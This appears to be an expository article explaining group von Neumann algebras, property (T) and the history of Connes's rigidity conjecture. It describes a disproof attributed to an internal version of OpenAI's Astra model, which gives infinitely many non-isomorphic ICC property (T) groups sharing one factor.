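# Astra's disproof of the Connes rigidity conjecture

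## Groups, their von Neumann algebras and the two conditions in the conjecture

Connes's rigidity conjecture belongs to the theory of operator algebras, which studies infinite-dimensional relatives of the algebra of n × n matrices. A standard construction turns any group G into an algebra of operators L(G), called its group von Neumann algebra. Different groups often give the same algebra. In the early 1980s the French mathematician Alain Connes conjectured that this never happens among infinite groups that satisfy two conditions, one on conjugacy classes (ICC) and one on unitary representations (Kazhdan's property (T)). On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published a disproof that an internal version of its model Astra had found. The disproof gives infinitely many different groups that satisfy both conditions and have the same algebra.

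### Groups

A group is a set with an associative multiplication, an identity element e, and an inverse for every element. The integers Z form a group under addition, with identity 0. The 3 × 3 integer matrices with determinant 1 form a group called SL₃(Z) under matrix multiplication. Z is abelian, meaning that the order in which two elements are combined doesn't matter, but SL₃(Z) is not.

Two groups are isomorphic if some one-to-one correspondence between their elements turns the multiplication of one into the multiplication of the other. The group of four rotations of a square is isomorphic to Z/4Z, the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 with addition modulo 4. The Klein four-group also has four elements, the pairs of bits, added coordinate by coordinate without carrying. It is not isomorphic to Z/4Z, because every pair of bits added to itself gives (0, 0), while in Z/4Z the element 1 has order 4, meaning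 that it takes four 1s to get back to 0. OpenAI's counterexample is based on this difference.

The conjugacy class of an element g is the set of its conjugates, which are the elements hgh⁻¹ for all h in the group. In the group of six permutations of three objects, the three swaps form one class. In an abelian group, hgh⁻¹ equals g, so every class has a single element.

A subgroup H has finite index in G if finitely many translates gH cover G, and the index is the number of translates needed. For example, the even integers have index 2 in Z. Two groups are commensurable if they contain isomorphic subgroups of finite index. Z and Z × Z/2Z are commensurable because Z × Z/2Z contains a copy of Z with index 2. They are not isomorphic, because only Z × Z/2Z has an element of order 2.

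All the groups in OpenAI's theorem are semidirect products. Suppose A is an abelian group and a group K acts on A by automorphisms, so that each k in K gives an isomorphism a ↦ k·a from A to itself. The semidirect product A ⋊ K consists of the pairs (a, k), with the multiplication

(a, k)(b, h) = (a + k·b, kh).

A small example is A = Z with K = {1, −1} acting by multiplication. The pair (a, k) corresponds to the map x ↦ kx + a of the number line, and Z ⋊ {1, −1} is the group of translations and reflections that map the integers to themselves. Conjugating an element of A by an element of K reproduces the action: (0, k)(a, 1)(0, k)⁻¹ = (k·a, 1). In the example, translation by 5 has exactly two conjugates, itself and translation by −5.

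A unitary representation π lets a group act on a Hilbert space, which is a vector space with lengths and angles, possibly of infinite dimension. It assigns to each group element g a unitary operator π(g), which is an invertible linear map that preserves lengths, so that π(gh) = π(g)π(h) for all g and h. For example, the integers act on the complex plane by rotations if n acts as multiplication by e^{inθ} for a fixed angle θ. When θ = 0, nothing moves, and this is the trivial representation.

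### The algebra L(G)

Let G be a countable group. The construction of L(G) starts with the Hilbert space ℓ²(G) of functions ξ from G to the complex numbers for which the sum of |ξ(g)|² over all g in G is finite. The functions δ_g, where δ_g equals 1 at g and 0 everywhere else, form an orthonormal basis of ℓ²(G).

Each group element g acts on this space by an operator λ(g) that sends δ_h to δ_{gh}. These operators are unitary because they permute the basis vectors, and they satisfy λ(g)λ(h) = λ(gh). So λ is a unitary representation, called the left regular representation. For G = Z, the operator λ(1) moves a two-way infinite sequence one place to the right.

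The finite linear combinations Σ a_g λ(g) form an algebra, called the group algebra, in which we multiply sums by expanding brackets. This is already L(G) if G is finite, but for infinite G we also include all bounded operators that are weak limits of elements of the group algebra. A family of operators xᵢ converges weakly to x if the inner product ⟨xᵢξ, η⟩ converges to ⟨xξ, η⟩ for every pair of vectors ξ and η, or equivalently, if each matrix entry converges in every basis.

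A von Neumann algebra is an algebra of bounded operators that contains the identity, is closed under weak limits, and contains the adjoint of each of its elements (the adjoint is the infinite-dimensional version of the conjugate transpose of a matrix). Von Neumann's double commutant theorem, which *Characters of surface groups* (2026) recalls, describes L(G) algebraically as the set of bounded operators that commute with every bounded operator that commutes with all the λ(g).

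The right shifts δ_h ↦ δ_{hg⁻¹} commute with all the left shifts, so every x in L(G) commutes with them. It follows that the single vector xδₑ determines x, because a right shift carries δₑ to any other basis vector. Writing xδₑ = Σ x_g δ_g, one can treat x as an infinite sum Σ x_g λ(g) with square-summable coefficients. (The converse fails: some square-summable families of coefficients give an unbounded operator, which does not belong to L(G).)

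The trace reads off the coefficient of the identity:

τ(x) = ⟨xδₑ, δₑ⟩ = xₑ.

So τ(λ(g)) is 1 if g = e and 0 otherwise. Like the trace of a matrix, τ satisfies τ(xy) = τ(yx). For group elements, this holds because gh = e exactly when hg = e. The other coefficients are also traces, since x_g = τ(xλ(g)⁻¹), but computing them this way requires knowing which element of the algebra is λ(g).

An isomorphism between L(G) and L(H) is a one-to-one correspondence that preserves sums, products and adjoints. It therefore preserves every property defined in those terms, such as whether multiplication is commutative, which elements are unitary, and which elements commute with all others. It does not have to send the operators λ(g) of G to the corresponding operators of H, which is why different groups can give the same algebra. Each λ(g) must go to a unitary in L(H), but many unitaries in L(H) do not come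 from elements of H.

For example, Z/4Z and the Klein four-group are not isomorphic, but their von Neumann algebras are. For either group, the four operators λ(g) are commuting unitary 4 × 4 matrices, so a single orthonormal basis makes all four diagonal. They are linearly independent, so they span the four-dimensional space of diagonal matrices. Both algebras therefore consist of the quadruples of complex numbers with entry-by-entry multiplication, and the trace is the average of the four entries. With the entries in a suitable order, the element 1 of Z/4Z becomes the quadruple (1, i, −1, −i). This quadruple is also a unitary element of the Klein four-group's algebra, but there it is a linear combination of group elements and not a group element itself, because the group elements have only 1 and −1 as entries.

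All infinite abelian groups G have the same von Neumann algebra L(G). Chifan, Ioana and colleagues (2021) recall in *Wreath-like products of groups and their von Neumann algebras I* that the Fourier transform identifies L(G) with the algebra of bounded measurable functions on the interval [0, 1]. Z, Z² and an infinite sum of copies of Z/2Z therefore have the same L(G), although Z needs one generator, Z² needs two, and every element of the infinite sum is its own inverse.

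### Factors and infinite conjugacy classes

The centre of an algebra consists of the elements that commute with all the others. It always contains the multiples of the identity operator 1. A von Neumann algebra whose centre contains nothing else is called a factor. Factors matter because every von Neumann algebra on a separable Hilbert space breaks up into them, in a continuous version of a direct sum. *Group extensions with infinite conjugacy classes* (2012) credits this result to von Neumann. The abelian examples above are as far from factors as possible, since each is its own centre.

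A II₁ factor ("type two-one") is an infinite-dimensional factor with a finite trace. The n × n matrices form a finite-dimensional factor with a trace. If one scales the trace τ so that the identity has trace τ(1) = 1, projections in the matrix algebra can only have the traces 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1, while in a II₁ factor every number between 0 and 1 is the trace of some projection. A II₁ factor has only one trace with τ(1) = 1, as *Introduction to Sofic and Hyperlinear groups and Connes' embedding conjecture* (2013) states for finite factors generally. An isomorphism between two II₁ factors therefore preserves this trace.

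Whether L(G) is a factor depends only on the sizes of the conjugacy classes of G. A group is ICC (for "infinite conjugacy classes") if it is infinite and every element except the identity has infinitely many conjugates. Murray and von Neumann proved in 1943 that, for infinite G, L(G) is a II₁ factor exactly when G is ICC. The full proof below is short and broadly follows *Locally compact groups acting on trees, the type I conjecture* (2016).

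Suppose first that G has a finite conjugacy class C other than {e}. Let z be the sum of the operators λ(c) over all c in C. For any h in G,

λ(h) z λ(h)⁻¹ = Σ λ(hch⁻¹) = z,

because conjugation by h only rearranges the finitely many elements of C. So z commutes with every λ(h), hence with all sums of them and with all weak limits of those sums. It lies in the centre of L(G) and is not a multiple of 1, so L(G) is not a factor. In Z ⋊ {1, −1}, for example, translation by 1 and translation by −1 make up a class, and the sum of their two shift operators is central.

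Suppose that G is ICC and that x lies in the centre of L(G). Then λ(h)xλ(h)⁻¹ = x for every h, and comparing coefficients gives x_{hgh⁻¹} = x_g, so the coefficients of x are constant on each conjugacy class. Every class except {e} is infinite, and the coefficients are square-summable, so they all vanish except possibly xₑ. Hence x is a multiple of 1, and L(G) is a factor. It is infinite-dimensional because G is infinite, and it has the trace τ, so it is a II₁ factor.

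*Classification of tensor decompositions for II₁ factors* (2019) lists the free groups on two or more generators as ICC, along with the group of all permutations of the natural numbers that move only finitely many numbers. In the free group on a and b, the elements bⁿab⁻ⁿ are infinitely many different conjugates of a. In the permutation group, the swap of 1 and 2 is conjugate to every other swap.

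SL₃(Z) is ICC as well. Let Eᵢⱼ be the matrix with a single 1 in row i and column j and zeros elsewhere, and suppose g in SL₃(Z) has only finitely many conjugates. Then the matrices in SL₃(Z) that commute with g form a subgroup of finite index, which contains a positive power of each matrix I + Eᵢⱼ with i ≠ j. This power is I + mEᵢⱼ for some m ≥ 1, so g commutes with every Eᵢⱼ with i ≠ j. Only multiples cI of the identity matrix do that, and determinant 1 requires c³ = 1, so c = 1 and g = I. SL₄(Z) is not ICC, because it contains −I, which commutes with every matrix.

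### Property (T)

David Kazhdan defined property (T) in a three-page paper in 1967. The T stands for the trivial representation. According to *Kazhdan's Property (T)*, by Bekka, de la Harpe and Valette, Kazhdan used the property to prove that many lattices are finitely generated. A lattice is a discrete subgroup of a continuous group such that the quotient has finite volume.

Let π be a unitary representation of a countable group G. It has almost invariant vectors if, for every finite set F of group elements and every ε > 0, there is a vector ξ of length 1 with

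‖π(g)ξ − ξ‖ < ε for all g in F.

The vector may depend on F and ε. A vector is invariant if every element of G fixes it. The group G has property (T) if every unitary representation with almost invariant vectors also has a nonzero invariant vector.

The integers do not have property (T). *Kazhdan's property (T) for Aut(Fn) and ELn(R)* (Ozawa, 2022) shows this with explicit vectors in ℓ²(Z). Let ξₖ be the unit vector equal to 1/√(2k + 1) on the integers from −k to k, and 0 elsewhere. A shift by one place changes ξₖ only at one point at each end, so it moves the vector a distance of √(2/(2k + 1)). This is about 0.1 for k = 100 and about 0.01 for k = 10,000. The distance is also small for a shift by m places once k is much larger than m. So ℓ²(Z) has almost invariant vectors, but it has no nonzero invariant vector, because an invariant vector must be a constant function on Z and the only square-summable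 constant function is 0.

The rotation representations of Z are another example. If θ is tiny but not zero, the generator 1 moves each unit vector by roughly θ, yet no nonzero vector is invariant. Z therefore has nontrivial representations arbitrarily close to the trivial one.

If a group has property (T), then some finite subset F and some ε > 0 work for all its representations, in the sense that any representation with a unit vector that every element of F moves by less than ε also has a nonzero invariant vector. Suppose no such pair exists. Then for each F and ε, there is a representation that has a unit vector that every element of F moves by less than ε, but no nonzero invariant vector. The direct sum of all these representations has almost invariant vectors but no nonzero invariant vector, which contradicts property (T).

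SL₃(Z) has property (T). Kazhdan proved this for SL₃(R), the group of real matrices (*Analysis on simple Lie groups and lattices* (2022) gives a detailed proof). SL₃(Z) is a lattice in SL₃(R), and a lattice has the property if and only if the surrounding group does. The six matrices I + Eᵢⱼ with i ≠ j generate SL₃(Z), and Ozawa reports a computer-assisted bound on how far they move a unit vector in a representation without invariant vectors. The squares of the six distances add up to more than 0.27, so at least one of the matrices moves the vector by more than √(0.27/6), or about 0.21. Z has no positive lower bound of this kind.

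*An Invitation to Analytic Group Theory* (Cohen and Gelander, 2024) illustrates the use of property (T) with a short proof that every countable group G with the property is finitely generated. For each finitely generated subgroup H, let G act on the square-summable functions on the set of translates gH, and take the direct sum of all these representations. If a finite set F generates H, then F fixes the function that is 1 on H and 0 on the other translates, so the direct sum has almost invariant vectors. By property (T) it has a nonzero invariant vector, and some component of that vector is a nonzero constant function on the translates of some H. A nonzero constant is square-summable only if there are finitely many translates, so this H has finite index in G. A finite generating set for H, together with one element from each translate, then generates G.

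Property (T) passes from a group to its quotients and its subgroups of finite index, and from a subgroup of finite index to the whole group. Commensurable groups therefore either both have property (T) or both lack it. Subgroups of infinite index need not inherit it, since SL₃(Z) has property (T) but contains copies of Z, which does not. SL₂(Z) lacks property (T) because it contains a free group with finite index, and that free group has Z as a quotient. A semidirect product A ⋊ K can lack property (T) even when K has it. For example, Z × SL₃(Z) is the semidirect product for the trivial action, and it lacks property (T) because Z is a quotient. For A ⋊ K to inherit property (T) from K, the action on A has to be strong enough, and relative property (T) makes this condition precise.

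A finite-index extension of an ICC group need not be ICC. If G is ICC, then G × Z/2Z contains G with index 2 but is not ICC, because the generator of Z/2Z commutes with every element.

Cohen and Gelander describe groups with property (T) as "not exactly big, but rather more rigid". For von Neumann algebras one can make this fairly concrete. Suppose G has property (T), and let u and v be two homomorphisms from G to the unitary elements of some L(H). Measure the size of an element x of L(H) by ‖x‖₂, the square root of the sum of the squares |x_h|² of its coefficients. The rule

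π(g)x = u(g) x v(g)⁻¹

defines a unitary representation of G on the completion of L(H) for this length. The identity operator 1 is a unit vector, and π(g) moves it by exactly ‖u(g) − v(g)‖₂. If u and v nearly agree on the finite set F, property (T) therefore yields a nonzero ξ with u(g)ξ = ξv(g) for every g in G. Near agreement on finitely many elements forces an exact relation on the whole group. Arguments of this kind leave little room for deforming one copy of G inside an algebra into another, and in 1980 Connes used property (T) to prove that, for an ICC group G that has it, L(G) has only countably many symmetries, up to those that come from conjugation by a unitary.

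A countable group G is amenable if ℓ²(G) has almost invariant vectors, as ℓ²(Z) does. An infinite amenable group can't have property (T), for the same reason as Z. Property (T) would give ℓ²(G) a nonzero invariant vector, which would be constant on an infinite set and so not square-summable. Connes proved in 1976 that all amenable ICC groups have the same von Neumann algebra, the hyperfinite II₁ factor. This factor loses "all algebraic information" about the group (Chifan, 2023, *Wreath-like product groups and rigidity aspects of their von Neumann algebras*), including its rank, its torsion (the elements of finite order) and its generators and relations. The ICC condition alone is therefore far from enough to recover a group from L(G). Connes conjectured the opposite for ICC groups with property (T), that each has a different factor.

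## Connes's conjecture and what was known before August 2026

Connes's conjecture is that if G and H are countable ICC groups with property (T) and L(G) is isomorphic to L(H), then G is isomorphic to H.

The conjecture assumes only that some isomorphism between the two algebras exists. That isomorphism may send the operators λ(g) to elements of L(H) that don't come from H, as happens with Z/4Z and the Klein four-group. It concludes only that the groups are isomorphic, and the group isomorphism need not be related to the algebra isomorphism. The operator algebraist Sorin Popa calls this the "classic form" in _Some open problems in W*-rigidity_ (2013), a list of problems for a talk in Paris. He adds a strong form, in which every isomorphism from L(G) to L(H) comes from an isomorphism δ from G to H. Up to conjugation by a unitary, the algebra isomorphism sends λ(g) to γ(g)λ(δ(g)), where the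 γ(g) are complex numbers of absolute value 1 with γ(gh) = γ(g)γ(h). A counterexample to the classic form also refutes the strong form.

It is enough to assume property (T) for one of the two groups, because a 1985 theorem of Connes and Jones implies that the other then has it too. The conjecture is therefore equivalent to the statement that every ICC group G with property (T) is W*-superrigid, meaning that every countable group H with L(H) isomorphic to L(G) is isomorphic to G.

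OpenAI traces the conjecture to Connes's article in the 1982 proceedings of a conference in Kingston, Ontario. It appears again in Connes's French book of 1990, and then as Problem 1 in an appendix to the fifth chapter of *Noncommutative Geometry* (1994). Many sources, including *Open problems in operator algebras* (2020) and a workshop report from the Banff International Research Station, date the conjecture to 1980, but that is the date of a theorem of Connes that led to it. The Kingston conference also met in July 1980, which may explain some of the confusion.

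The Connes embedding problem, a separate question, is whether every II₁ factor on a separable Hilbert space embeds in an ultrapower of the hyperfinite II₁ factor. Such an embedding exists when, for any finitely many elements of the factor, there are matrices of some finite size whose products have nearly the same traces. In 2020 Ji, Natarajan, Vidick, Wright and Yuen used a theorem in quantum complexity theory to show that the answer is no. This had no bearing on the rigidity conjecture, which is about how many groups can produce the same factor.

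### The theorem of 1980

Let M be a II₁ factor and p a projection in M with trace t. The operators pxp, for x in M, form another II₁ factor, called Mᵗ, which depends only on t up to isomorphism. (For t > 1, one does the same with matrices over M.) The fundamental group of M is the set of all t > 0 for which Mᵗ is isomorphic to M. It is a group under multiplication. Murray and von Neumann introduced it and showed that for the hyperfinite factor it contains every positive number. De la Harpe, in *Operator algebras, free groups and other groups*, quotes their "disappointing observation" that they knew nothing about fundamental groups beyond that one theorem.

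Connes proved in 1980 that if G is ICC and has property (T), then L(G) has a countable fundamental group and a countable outer automorphism group (the automorphisms of L(G), up to conjugation by a unitary).

The argument for automorphisms is short, and it comes back below. Property (T) supplies a finite subset F of G and a number ε > 0 that work for all unitary representations of G. Write M for L(G). It has a countable dense subset for the length ‖x‖₂, so any uncountable collection of automorphisms contains two, α and β, for which the unitaries u(g) = α(λ(g)) and v(g) = β(λ(g)) are less than ε apart for every g in F. As the previous section showed, there is then a nonzero ξ with

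u(g)ξ = ξv(g) for every g in G.

Taking adjoints gives ξ\*u(g) = v(g)ξ\*, and hence

ξ\*ξ v(g) = ξ\*u(g)ξ = v(g) ξ\*ξ.

So ξ\*ξ commutes with all the v(g), which generate M. Since M is a factor, ξ\*ξ is a multiple of 1. After rescaling, ξ is a unitary, and α and β differ by conjugation by ξ. Any uncountable collection of automorphisms therefore contains two that are equal in the outer automorphism group, so that group is countable.

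Connes also conjectured that the fundamental group of L(G) is trivial for every such G, that is, contains only the number 1. Popa points out that the strong form of the rigidity conjecture would imply this. For about forty years, no example of such a G with the fundamental group of L(G) trivial was known. The talk *Fundamental group of certain property (T) factors* (February 2021) presented the first.

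### Two reasons to expect rigidity

When Connes wrote, most of the known infinite groups with property (T) were lattices in Lie groups, and the main examples were lattices of higher rank. (SLₙ(R) has rank n − 1, so SL₃(Z) is one of them.) Theorems of Mostow and Margulis had shown that these lattices are extremely rigid. Zhou (2026), _ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity_, states the relevant version for irreducible higher-rank lattices in connected semisimple real Lie groups with trivial centre and no compact factors. If two such lattices are isomorphic as abstract groups, then so are the Lie groups that contain them. The multiplication table of SL₃(Z) therefore determines the Lie group SL₃(R). Rigidity can fail in rank one. For example, the fundamental group of a surface of genus 2 is a lattice in PSL₂(R) in a continuum of essentially different ways.

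De la Harpe also presents the conjecture as suggested by Margulis's superrigidity theorem. The analogy is loose. Mostow and Margulis start from a discrete group and recover the continuous group around it, whereas Connes wanted to start from an algebra and recover a discrete group inside it. Their theorems also use the geometry of the Lie group, and an arbitrary group with property (T) has no such geometry.

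The other reason was the contrast with amenable groups. A von Neumann algebra M on a Hilbert space is injective if there is a projection of norm 1 from the space of all bounded operators onto M. Connes proved in 1976 that the only injective II₁ factor on a separable Hilbert space is the hyperfinite one, in which an increasing sequence of matrix algebras is weakly dense. For an ICC group G, L(G) is injective exactly when G is amenable, so all countable amenable ICC groups give the hyperfinite factor. Murray and von Neumann had already proved this in 1943 for countable ICC groups in which every finite set generates a finite subgroup, and had shown that the free group on two generators gives a different factor.

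De la Harpe gives an example of uncountably many non-isomorphic groups with the same factor. For a set S of prime numbers, let K_S be the field obtained by adjoining √p to the rational numbers for every p in S. The maps x ↦ ax + b with a and b in K_S and a ≠ 0 form an amenable ICC group, and this group has the same factor for every S. Different sets S give non-isomorphic groups, and there are uncountably many sets S.

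Another example uses wreath products. The wreath product A ≀ K is the semidirect product of K with a direct sum of copies of A, one for each element of K, where K acts by permuting the copies. Popa notes in *Classification and rigidity in operator algebras arising from free groups* (2013) that the groups Z ≀ Zⁿ for n = 1, 2, 3, … all have the same factor.

Amenable ICC groups lack property (T), so Connes's theorem gives no counterexample to the conjecture. It doesn't give much support either, because non-amenable groups without property (T) can also share a factor. As Ioana, Popa and Vaes (2010) recall in *A class of superrigid group von Neumann algebras*, Dykema proved in 1993 that, for n ≥ 2, the free product of any n infinite amenable groups has the same factor as the free group on n generators. For example, the free product of two copies of Z² has the same factor as the free product of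 two copies of Z. If property (T) prevented such coincidences, non-amenability alone could not be the reason.

### Telling factors apart and counting groups

Cowling and Haagerup obtained the first substantial evidence in 1989, from a number that one can compute from the group or from its algebra. Given a function φ on G that is nonzero at only finitely many elements, consider the map

Σ x_g λ(g) ↦ Σ φ(g) x_g λ(g),

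which cuts an infinite sum down to a finite one. Now look for a sequence of such functions that converges to 1 at every g, while the norms of the corresponding maps stay below some constant c. (The norm here is the completely bounded norm, which also takes into account what the map does to matrices with entries in L(G).) The Cowling–Haagerup constant is the smallest c that is possible. It is 1 for amenable groups, and it can be infinite.

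The constant depends only on L(G), and a lattice has the same constant as the Lie group that contains it. For Sp(n,1), the symmetry group of n-dimensional quaternionic hyperbolic space, the constant is 2n − 1 when n ≥ 2, and lattices in these groups have property (T). A lattice in Sp(2,1) therefore has constant 3 and a lattice in Sp(3,1) has constant 5, so their von Neumann algebras are not isomorphic. But two lattices in the same Sp(n,1) have the same constant, even if they are not isomorphic. For simple Lie groups of higher rank with finite centre, the constant is infinite, so it can't distinguish SL₃(Z) from SL₅(Z), for example.

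Popa instead asked how badly the conjecture could fail. In an address to the 2006 International Congress of Mathematicians in Madrid, he proved that at most countably many ICC groups with property (T), up to isomorphism, can share one factor. The argument about automorphisms proves this when combined with a theorem of Cornulier, cited by Chifan and colleagues, that every group with property (T) is a quotient of a hyperbolic group with property (T). Hyperbolic groups are finitely generated groups whose large-scale geometry is negatively curved. A finite list of generators and relations defines each one, so there are only countably many up to isomorphism.

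Suppose that uncountably many non-isomorphic groups H with property (T) all had the same factor M. Then uncountably many of them would be quotients of a single hyperbolic group P with property (T). For each of these H, composing the quotient map from P to H with the inclusion of H in M gives a homomorphism from P to the unitaries of M whose image generates M. Since there are uncountably many such homomorphisms, two of them, u and v, must nearly agree on the finite subset of P given by property (T). The calculation from the 1980 theorem then gives a unitary ξ with u(g) = ξv(g)ξ\* for every g in P. So u and v have the same kernel. The two corresponding groups H are both isomorphic to the quotient of P by that kernel, which contradicts the assumption that they are not isomorphic to each other.

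The theorem rules out cases like that of the groups over the fields K_S, where uncountably many groups have the same factor. It leaves open whether the number of groups for one factor is always 1, as Connes conjectured, or can be 2 or infinite.

In his 2013 list for the Paris talk, Popa proposed an intermediate problem, which was to prove the conjecture "up to finite classes", so that the map from groups to factors is finite-to-one. OpenAI describes this as a question, whether only finitely many such groups can share a factor, and *Open problems in operator algebras*, last updated in February 2023, also puts it as a question. OpenAI's infinite family shows that the answer is no.

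### Superrigid groups

Most of the later progress used deformation/rigidity theory, which Popa began to develop in the early 2000s. It applies to algebras in which one part is easy to deform and another resists deformation. The standard example comes from a Bernoulli action, in which a group K shifts a family of independent random numbers, one for each element of K. The functions of these numbers and the group K together generate an algebra called a crossed product. If A is an abelian group with more than one element, then L(A ≀ K) is such a crossed product.

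Ioana and colleagues describe one way to deform such an algebra, which multiplies the part of each function that depends on exactly n of the random numbers by ρⁿ, where ρ is slightly below 1. As ρ tends to 1, each element of the algebra returns to its original value, but elements that depend on many of the random numbers return slowly, because ρⁿ is small when n is large. If a subgroup has property (T), the elements of its algebra must return at a uniform rate, so they must depend, up to small errors, on a bounded number of the random numbers. With more work, one can show that the subgroup's algebra lies essentially inside L(K), up to conjugation by a unitary.

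With this method Popa proved a strong rigidity theorem, which *Rigidity for von Neumann algebras* (2017) states as follows. Suppose the crossed product of a Bernoulli action of an ICC group is isomorphic to the crossed product of a free ergodic measure-preserving action of a group with property (T). Then the two groups are isomorphic, and so are the actions. ("Ergodic" means that every invariant set has probability 0 or 1.) It follows that if K₁ and K₂ are ICC groups with property (T), and Z ≀ K₁ and Z ≀ K₂ have the same factor, then these wreath products are isomorphic. *Rigidity results for Bernoulli actions and their von Neumann algebras* calls this kind of result a relative version of Connes's conjecture. The conjecture does not cover the wreath products, which lack property (T) because adding up the coordinates maps Z ≀ K onto Z. The theorem also compares wreath products only with each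 other, and leaves open whether some entirely different group has the same factor.

Ioana, Popa and Vaes removed the second limitation in 2010, when they found the first W*-superrigid groups. Their construction starts with any non-amenable group N and the wreath product B = N ≀ Z. B permutes the set I of translates bZ of its subgroup Z, so it also acts on a direct sum of copies of Z/2Z, one for each element of I. The resulting semidirect product G is W*-superrigid. The strong form also holds for these groups, and L(G)ᵗ is the algebra of a group only when t = 1.

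Nothing in the algebra marks the group elements, so the proof recovers the group from a map. Suppose that M = L(H) for some group H. Then there is a map Δ from M to the tensor product of M with itself that sends each group element h to h ⊗ h. The elements of H are exactly the unitaries u in M with Δ(u) = u ⊗ u, so knowing Δ amounts to knowing H. If M is also L(G), then G gives a second such map. Most of the proof shows that, for the groups G above, the two maps are the same up to conjugation by a unitary.

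Ioana, Popa and Vaes also found a criterion for any two ICC groups G and H with L(G) = L(H) = M. Distinct elements of G are orthogonal unit vectors in the norm ‖x‖₂, so the distance between them is √2. Suppose there is a number d < √2 such that every element of H is within distance d of some element of G, up to a complex factor of absolute value 1. Then a single unitary in M conjugates H into G up to such factors, and the two groups are isomorphic. A counterexample to Connes's conjecture therefore cannot satisfy this condition. For every ε > 0, some element of H must have all its coefficients x_g smaller than ε in absolute value when written as a sum Σ x_g λ(g) over G.

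The same paper also proves that if A is a finite abelian group with more than one element and n ≥ 2, then infinitely many non-isomorphic groups have the same factor as A ≀ PSLₙ(Z), where PSLₙ(Z) is SLₙ(Z) divided by its centre. For any nontrivial torsion-free group K (one in which only the identity has finite order), some torsion-free group has the same factor as A ≀ K, although A ≀ K contains non-identity elements of finite order. So the factor of an ICC group does not in general determine whether the group has torsion. As OpenAI notes, these wreath products lack property (T), so they are not counterexamples to the conjecture. But they show that infinitely many groups can have the same factor even when the groups are far from amenable.

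For another decade nobody could show that even one ICC group with property (T) was W*-superrigid. The method relied on deformations of the algebra, but as Chifan and colleagues explain, an algebra with useful deformations usually doesn't come from a group with property (T). At a 2018 workshop at the American Institute of Mathematics, Vaes posed the problem of finding one example.

In 2021, Chifan, Ioana, Osin and Sun used groups they call wreath-like products to prove that some groups with property (T) are W*-superrigid. Like a wreath product, such a group G contains a direct sum of copies of a group A, and conjugation permutes the copies as a quotient B of G permutes their indices. But G need not be a semidirect product of this sum and B, which allows many wreath-like products to have property (T). Their theorem is that G is W*-superrigid if it has property (T), A is abelian and nontrivial,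 B is a nontrivial ICC subgroup of a hyperbolic group, and, for each index, the elements of B that fix it form an amenable group.

Any torsion-free hyperbolic group P with property (T) gives examples, such as a torsion-free lattice in Sp(2,1) with compact quotient. Let h be an element of P other than the identity, let k be a large number, and let N be the smallest normal subgroup of P that contains hᵏ. Dividing P by the commutator subgroup of N makes the image of N abelian and gives a wreath-like product in which A is Z and B is P/N. This product has property (T) because it is a quotient of P. A variation gives uncountably many W*-superrigid groups with property (T).

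Connes conjectured that all ICC groups with property (T) are W*-superrigid, and Chifan and colleagues showed that some of them are. *Charmenability of higher rank arithmetic groups* (2021) is too generous in crediting their work with having "solved" the conjecture, since it also describes the conjecture as "still wide open" for higher-rank lattices.

### What specialists thought of the general conjecture

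The conjecture remained a major open problem. *Open problems in operator algebras* lists it in its opening section, among the general outstanding problems of the field. In *Some Applications of Group Theoretic Rips Constructions*, Chifan, Das and Khan (2019) found new infinite families of groups with property (T) whose factors are all different, and presented these as "positive evidence" for the conjecture. _W*-superrigidity for property (T) groups with infinite center_ (2025) proposes a version of the conjecture for groups that are not ICC because their centre is infinite, and proves several cases.

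Many specialists, however, cared more about particular groups than about the full statement. In his list, Popa singles out PSLₙ(Z) for different n as a special case to check. Slides for a 2022 colloquium at ICMAT, a mathematics institute in Madrid, use "Connes' rigidity conjecture" to mean that PSLₙ(Z) and PSLₘ(Z) have different factors for 3 ≤ n < m, and call the statement for all groups with property (T) a "stronger form". *Noncommutative ergodic theory of higher rank lattices* (2021) calls the general conjecture "bold" and formulates a separate version for higher-rank lattices.

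Zhou, who found a counterexample independently of OpenAI, writes that the general conjecture had come to seem "too broad" as the supply of groups with property (T) grew far beyond lattices. Zhou wrote this after the disproof, so it may reflect hindsight. But in 2013 Popa had already proposed aiming for a weaker statement, that the conjecture holds up to finite classes. The proofs of W*-superrigidity also gave little reason to expect the full conjecture, because each relied on a special structure in the group, such as a wreath-like product over a hyperbolic group, rather than on property (T) alone.

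## What OpenAI published and how the result was produced

OpenAI released the disproof on 1 August 2026 with nine other results, on subjects from sphere packing to graph theory. Its announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, credits all ten to "an internal version of Astra, our next major model". Astra is a general-purpose AI model. It went on sale on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

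The proofs are in a 249-page paper, *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science*, which lists OpenAI as its only author. OpenAI's second volume, *How the Ideas Came Together*, retraces the search for each proof, and a public repository contains a Lean certificate for each result. Chapter 4 of each volume covers the disproof of Connes's conjecture, on printed pages 94 to 111 of the paper and pages 15 to 19 of the second volume.

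### The theorem

The main theorem of Chapter 4 is that there are groups Λ, Γ₀, Γ₁, Γ₂, … with these properties:

- Each of them is finitely generated and ICC, and has property (T).
- No two of them are isomorphic.
- They all have the same von Neumann algebra, so L(Γₙ) ≅ L(Λ) for every n ≥ 0.
- For every n ≥ 0, Γₙ has a subgroup of index 2⁴ⁿ that is isomorphic to Γ₀.

Λ and Γ₀ alone refute the conjecture. The infinite family also settles Popa's finite-to-one question, and Popa's countability theorem rules out any larger family.

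The last property implies that Γ₁ contains a copy of Γ₀ with index 16 and Γ₂ contains one with index 256, so all the Γₙ are commensurable. Λ is not commensurable with any of them, because every finite-index subgroup of Γₙ contains an element of order 4 and Λ has none. So the algebra of an ICC group with property (T) does not determine the group even up to commensurability.

### How the chapter is organised

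Chapter 4 has six sections. After the introduction, Section 2 collects standard facts about group von Neumann algebras, property (T) and the Fourier transform. It also includes a lemma that greatly shortens the later work by showing that any group with the same von Neumann algebra as an ICC group with property (T) is also ICC and has property (T). The lemma combines theorems of Murray and von Neumann and of Connes and Jones.

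Section 3 constructs a group K of 4 × 4 matrices whose entries are polynomials with integer coefficients. Section 4 constructs two abelian groups D and E₀ on which K acts, and defines Λ = D ⋊ K and Γ₀ = E₀ ⋊ K. It also proves that Λ and Γ₀ have the same algebra but are not isomorphic. Section 5 proves that Λ is ICC and has property (T), and the lemma then gives both properties for Γ₀. This step, on page 106, completes the disproof. Section 6 changes the construction of E₀ to produce the other groups Γₙ, and ends on page 110.

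The most recent theorem that the chapter uses without proof is Ershov and Jaikin-Zapirain's 2010 result that a large class of matrix groups has property (T). The tools for a counterexample had therefore existed for sixteen years. The proof does not use deformation/rigidity theory, which led to most of the positive results.

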